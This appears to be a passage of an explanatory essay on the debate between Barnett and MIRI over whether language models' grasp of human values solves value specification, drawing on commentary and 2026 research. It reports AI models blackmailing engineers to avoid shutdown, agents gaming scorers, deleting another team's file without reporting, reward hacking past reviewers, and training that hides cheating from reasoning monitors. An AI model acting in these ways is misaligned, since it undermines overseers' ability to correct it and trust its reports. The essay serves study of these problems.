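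A commenter, Max H, answered that "predictor" can be a literal description. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of one), and a programmer decides what to do with those probabilities. Max H also doubted that GPT-4 had room for anything like human motivation. When someone asks for a dangerous recipe, the reply will begin with "Here" or "Sorry", and that first token mostly determines whether the model complies. The network therefore has to understand the question and make the decision in a single pass. A person, by contrast, might wonder who was asking, think about the stakes, and reconsider halfway through. Turner broadly agreed. The argument is weaker for newer models, which often write out long reasoning before they answer.

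Vojta Kovarik, who otherwise sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences. In Kovarik's view, the problem is getting powerful AIs to care robustly. They would have to care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, generalise correctly, and keep doing so under much more optimisation pressure. Kovarik would find it encouraging if models could resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their safety training) without separate filters on their inputs and outputs.

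Zack Davis turned this disagreement into a dialogue, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. Simplicia shows Doomimir a conversation in which a user tells GPT-4 that it needs to be shut down so its goals can be adjusted, and GPT-4 cooperates. Doomimir dismisses this as roleplay, because a different prompt would make the model claim to be a cat or a rock. Simplicia replies that "a simulation of an agent is an agent". She argues that a language model does useful work by extending the steps a human would use to reason, so the character it plays does the work.

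Doomimir also compares the model to a captured alien whom people force to act in a play. Even if she learns her lines perfectly, her captors learn little about what she would do if she became much more intelligent. One reader of *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* objected that the metaphor assumes there is an actress, a separate agent inside GPT-4 with goals of its own. Another reader thought Simplicia's example was no better, because the user only types a sentence about shutting something down and never tries to do it.

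Both objections are fair. GPT-4's polite answer is weak evidence about how an AI would respond to a real shutdown, and Doomimir has no evidence that the actress exists.

### Using the model as a judge

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to find out what Barnett would build. In his summary of the plan, developers use a successor to GPT-4 as a reward model by asking it whether outcomes are good or bad. They then train an AI agent on many kinds of tasks, with the reward model grading the immediate results. The plan assumes some solution to inner alignment, and it is complete once the developers fix the bugs.

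Barnett said this was basically what he was proposing, though he didn't want to commit to the exact sequence and hoped for a better plan. He thought the general strategy had a more than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction.

Kokotajlo then asked what the agent would be trying to achieve. It might want outcomes that the reward model scores highly, in which case it could tamper with the reward model. It might want outcomes that the reward model *would* score highly if it were working normally. Or it might want to be honest and do good. Barnett chose the second option, though he wasn't sure he fully understood the distinction. He used "a solution to inner alignment" to mean that the agent would keep following its objectives in situations unlike its training. He compared the agent to a child who learns that murder is wrong and still doesn't want to murder anyone as a powerful adult.

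Kokotajlo pointed out that AIs had been generalising beyond their training for years. But they can do this in many ways, and smarter AIs will have new ones, such as working out what earns a high score and doing that. Making sure an AI ends up with exactly the intended objective sounded to him like "basically the whole alignment problem". He was also sceptical of the objective Barnett had chosen, because an agent that read a paper containing harmful text that fools a normally working reward model would have reason to produce that text even after training had ended.

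The 50% figure is therefore little evidence of how likely alignment is to succeed, because the plan takes the most disputed step for granted. Barnett had acknowledged this, telling another commenter that completely solving inner alignment would probably require a detailed understanding of how neural networks work inside, and that he didn't think researchers were close. His narrower claim still holds despite Kokotajlo's questions, because developers with a decent reward model but no solution to inner alignment are better off than developers with neither.

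### MIRI's position in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that present training methods will give a mature AI complicated preferences that nobody can predict and that are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Their main analogy is again evolution, and they argue that nobody looking at natural selection would have predicted that humans would enjoy ice cream. They consider a chatbot's friendliness poor evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. In their view, many different goals could lead an AI to play a nice character, and most of them would turn out badly once a powerful AI pursued them hard.

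Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this reasoning would let someone explain away any good behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work will destroy the world, according to its critics.

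The cookies are only a loose parallel, because people already know a lot about what motivates colleagues, and a colleague, unlike a neural network, has not been adjusted millions of times to produce the desired behavior. Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive about evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think a better comparison is a child who grows up where everyone believes lending money at interest is immoral, and who will very likely come to believe it too.

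Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from real systems in their online appendix. They list AIs that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users, or praised Hitler, and attribute this behaviour to "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are recognisably human failings. One reader of their essay thought that hardly mattered, since a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster. An AI could have picked up the wrong motives from the same human writing it used to learn right from wrong, which matters more for Barnett's original argument.

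### Teaching values to Claude

Anthropic now trains its Claude models partly on a written statement of values. The new version, published in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*, mostly explains in plain language why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In 2013, Bensinger had assumed that programmers would need to code an AI's goals before it could understand a sentence about them. Anthropic can describe the goals it wants Claude to have in ordinary sentences because the model already understands them.

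Anthropic doesn't assume that this is enough to make Claude want what its constitution describes. When aims conflict, the constitution generally puts safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of ethics. Anthropic says this is because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of training changes a model's behaviour. They started from an earlier finding that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic attributed this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

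The obvious remedy is to train a model on examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that this reduced blackmail from 22% to 15% of cases, and that the rate fell to 3% when the example responses also included ethical deliberation.

In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma rather than the model. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models on this advice cut their own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter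 companion post, reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, while Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time.

In 2023, Barnett's side lacked a specific way to use a model's grasp of ethics to change what the model does, and these results provide one. Models trained to tell other people what was right then acted better themselves, which would be surprising if knowing values and wanting them were entirely separate. But the results are still about behaviour, and Bensinger's AI that secretly wants digits of pi would pass the same test.

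In the same experiments, training directly on cases like the test had a narrow effect, improving scores on that test but not on separate audits. 1a3orn had expected increasingly fine feedback to fill in a model's missing values, but in this case the models look more like Bensinger's example of an AI that learns to like carbon but never learns to like diamond specifically.

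## Whether human-level judgement of outcomes is good enough

Using a language model to judge outcomes requires both a model that judges well and an AI that cares about its verdicts. Barnett expected that models would soon judge outcomes about as well as people do. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he called demanding more than this unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI had written. Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building refers to "all the judgments you would make" and places them in the reader's brain. Barnett took this to mean that the target was an ordinary person's judgement, not an ideal moral function that people can only partly access.

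### What Soares thought was missing

In the fullest reply, Soares wrote that the hard part of value specification is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", so that the results stay good even when something very powerful pursues them as hard as it can. He did not think the hard part was knowing, for example, to call 911 when someone is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

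Soares thought that if a person's mind could be copied into a computer, a civilisation of copies might eventually build a wonderful future, but that very little of what would make this possible shows up in the person's answers to ethical dilemmas. So he wasn't asking for an AI that was better at ethics than people are. He also cited from memory an old example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI is unsure whether its goal is what humans value or what they give a thumbs-up. The AI can settle the question by building something that only looks good to people, since they will rate it highly.

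Barnett thought Soares was underrating GPT-4, which picks up on moral nuances much subtler than Alice's flat tyre. He assumed that ordinary people could identify things robustly worth optimising for, and said GPT-4 could nearly do so too. He asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people can do but models won't be able to do by, say, 2028.

Soares replied "Nope!" to the assumption that ordinary people can judge outcomes well enough. He said they can't, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimiser. When Barnett said he was also counting indirect methods, such as group deliberation, Soares agreed that sufficiently careful humans could do it that way.

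An indirect method, such as CEV, defines the target as whatever certain people would conclude after enough reflection. Soares's best guess was that this is the right general way to describe goodness to a computer, and he said that value learning isn't all that hard if indirection works. But he thought it mattered a great deal whose reflection the AI consults. Pointing a superintelligence at GPT's model of a human would probably turn out much worse than pointing it at a careful human, because small flaws in how the model represents people doing philosophy would grow into large differences in what the modelled people end up wanting.

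Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reproduces each step of someone's reflection correctly 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent and never corrected, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real reflection corrects some mistakes, and people make many too, so how much worse the model would do depends on whether further thought can catch its errors.

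Soares eventually said he did not expect a model trained only on data up to 1990 to come up with something like CEV if asked what superintelligent machines should do. An ordinary model can't take this test, because its training data include decades of discussion of Yudkowsky's ideas. Soares called the test only tangentially relevant, since a model could understand why indirection is useful and still be a bad target to point an AI at. The test also provides little evidence about Barnett's claim, which concerned average human judgement, because hardly any humans had come up with CEV by 1990.

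Soares said he didn't dispute that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at judging outcomes, but he disagreed about how valuable that was, even for the part of alignment that he considered less than 20% of the problem.

### How high the standard should be

The commenter Vaniver agreed that GPT-4 was "pretty good" at extracting human preferences, but thought the world would need something substantially better as AIs gained capability and influence. Vaniver also thought MIRI had always said this. Vaniver argued that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires more than people's present judgement, and that MIRI's writers probably would not have worried about doing philosophy to a deadline if they had thought contemporary philosophy was good enough.

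Barnett had three questions in return:

- If the problem was superhuman moral judgement, why did Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with Mickey Mouse's broom?
- Would a very moral and intelligent human who became godlike, with their moral faculties intact, destroy the world?
- Why does Yudkowsky prefer enhancing human intelligence, or uploading alignment researchers, to building AI from scratch, if those people wouldn't have superhuman moral judgement either?

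Vaniver answered "probably yes" to the question about the godlike human. Such a person would have to leave others free while preventing catastrophes, and could get that balance wrong in many ways. Morality also differs between roles, so a good neighbour may not make a good judge or general, and people have done very little practical thinking about how to be a good god-emperor. Vaniver understood Yudkowsky's view of enhancement to be that intelligence helps with moral judgement, and that starting from humans is the least bad option, though not a safe one.

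The broom example is harder to explain away, because nobody needs superhuman ethics to know that Mickey doesn't want a flood. Another commenter complained that people were defending a very high standard with examples, like the burning building, that need only common sense. Someone replied that the building example still works if the AI is more capable, because it might tell you that your mother is fine and fake a phone call from her to keep you happy. This is a good answer, but the judge in this case lacks information rather than moral understanding, since any ordinary person would condemn the fake call if they knew about it.

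Barnett regarded CEV as an aspiration, and *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* supports him with a passage from Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky wrote that current techniques couldn't deliver even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1", and that he wasn't talking about perfect goals or dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. An average person's values more than meet that standard.

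Bensinger also denied that moral skill was the crux. He would bet that making a superintelligence corrigible takes far fewer bits of information than making it behave like a trustworthy human, which in turn takes far fewer than implementing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He would be satisfied with an AI that built the technology to scan and emulate human brains, then shut itself down. Such an AI might never need to think about population ethics, or about anything else outside one room.

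He was pessimistic for other reasons. He thought that even corrigibility takes a lot of bits to specify, and that training an AI to be competent and efficient works against it. He also thought developers can't safely provide good training data for some of what matters, such as how a superintelligence should behave in a realistic environment where it could destroy the world. A model with human-level judgement could grade written descriptions of such cases, but developers would still not have seen how the superintelligence behaves in them.

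Another commenter asked what human-level moral reasoning in an AI would add, given that humans can already do it. Barnett said he wasn't arguing that it would help with alignment, although it might. A fairly easy answer, which the commenter partly gave, is that a model can judge enormous numbers of new cases without anyone hiring thousands of people.

### Two meanings of "human values"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concluded that participants in the thread were using two definitions of human values. Barnett and most commenters meant what people report when asked what they value or would do, which anyone can find out by asking GPT-4 or a random person. MIRI meant what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would output. Working that out would require developing new concepts and moral arguments, which Byrnes thought was about as hard as making scientific discoveries and far beyond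 GPT-4. If the comparison holds, models should get closer to being able to do this as they improve at original research. Byrnes also doubted that MIRI's definition was coherent.

As evidence of MIRI's usage, he quoted a 2008 passage by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain, and would have to argue about them before they knew what they thought. No set of human-labelled examples could therefore convey the whole boundary of "good".

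Barnett accepted this as a description of the full problem, but argued that MIRI had also considered a smaller problem hard. Yudkowsky had advised first building a "task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited jobs for its users. The alternative, a "sovereign", would act on its own judgement and need something like CEV. According to Arbital, building a task AGI instead might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Telling a task AGI to cure cancer without killing patients would be simpler than describing all of human value, but still hard. Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on this smaller problem because it does what users mean, points out ambiguities and completes limited tasks safely.

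The Arbital material supports Barnett's account of the history, since it describes a difficult specification problem that doesn't require ideal values. But solving that problem also requires users to be able to check that the AI's plan is acceptable by asking further questions. GPT-4's plans are usually simple enough for users to do this. With a much more capable AI, a person with perfectly good values could still approve a disastrous plan because they couldn't understand it.

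### How search magnifies small errors

Zvi Mowshowitz gave a different reason why good everyday judgement might not be enough. GPT-4 learned from human feedback, so it has learned which answers people approve of when they don't have long to think. For now this looks a lot like common sense. He argued that under much stronger optimisation, the difference between what people approve of and what they want would matter more, and the problem of a genie that grants wishes too literally would return for a different reason.

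Suppose a judge badly overrates one outcome in 10,000 and rates every other outcome correctly. An AI draws N outcomes independently and picks the one the judge rates highest. If an overrated outcome always gets a higher rating than the good ones, the chance that the AI picks a bad outcome is 1 − 0.9999^N.

| Options searched | Judge wrong once in 10,000 | Judge wrong once in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
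| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

A person choosing among ten options can trust this judge, but an AI searching through 10,000 options cannot. If the judge were 100 times more accurate, the AI could search about 100 times as many options at the same risk. Human judgement may therefore work well for humans partly because they consider so few options.

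The search would be safer if a good option scored just as highly as an overrated one, or if a second judge with different blind spots caught the mistake. It would be riskier if an AI deliberately looked for high scores, because it could find the judge's mistakes much faster than random draws would.

In an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith accepts that if an AI optimises extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals, the result will be roughly worthless to humans. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely. For this, the most important motives are an AI's objections to particular actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. These objections can be imperfect, and even strange, as long as they hold up in the situations the AI actually meets. He compares them to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would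 make but can still be reliable enough to use.

This seems right for AIs of moderate ability. A judge that only has to recognise attempts to seize power has an easier job than one that has to rank every possible future. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, accepts that an AI might find a harmful plan that its objections don't quite cover. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

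### Barnett's forecasts and the evidence from agents

In 2023, Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. He also expected them to tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, and he offered to bet on this.

A 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov described a cleaning robot that breaks things because its reward function doesn't mention them. In another discussion, Barnett proposed a test in which, between 2024 and 2029, someone builds a robot that cleans a room well, breaks no vases, respects basic moral norms and lets people shut it down. He thought this would solve much of the problem as people had described it in 2019, but he predicted that many on LessWrong would say they had never thought it was the hard part.

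One commenter cited an older exchange about vases, in which a participant had warned that a method might work for cleaning robots but stop working somewhere short of superintelligence. Barnett replied that a robot able to do all this in many environments would probably rely on methods that scale well beyond human intelligence, if not all the way.

Shah recalled that when he entered the field in late 2017, he thought of alignment as constructing a utility function, with the fragility of value as a key challenge. "In hindsight this was clearly wrong," he wrote, though he warned against reading too much into posts written for machine-learning researchers. Paul Christiano, by contrast, recalled that he had long expected AIs to predict human ratings well before they became dangerous, and had worried more about deception and about plans too clever for people to understand. So Barnett was right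 that the older worry extended beyond MIRI, but not everyone shared it.

By 2026, developers were giving AI agents long jobs in real software environments, which test the cauldron forecast better than conversations do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

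One case Faisal describes is a lot like the broom. An agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Barnett's forecast looks good for the best models and poor for the worst. The gap between them suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that CyberScoop reported in July 2026, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers thought the cause was how developers train and align them. But *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived. The catalogue can't show how common such cases are, but these don't look like simple misunderstandings of what the user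 meant.

When users in the British tests challenged models about breaking the rules, the models said that doing so was wrong in under half of their answers. Barnett had based his forecast about judgement on GPT-4's sensible answers to ethical questions, but a model may do worse at judging its own conduct. That would be a serious weakness in a model that developers use to grade similar models.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. That instruction practically encourages agents to treat the tests as the goal, so this is a fairly direct case of optimising a proxy. Adding an AI reviewer didn't stop the cheating. After the reviewer had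 rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, compared with 94% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat.

Christiano had worried that reinforcement learning over long tasks, which rewards an AI for results, would make alignment harder. When language models first succeeded mostly by imitating text, he acknowledged he had overestimated the role of reinforcement learning but still thought it could become more important. If it does, GPT-4's restraint may be a poor guide to later systems, since a model trained to imitate people is less likely to exploit a scoring rule than one rewarded for high scores.

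Training can also hide cheating instead of preventing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.
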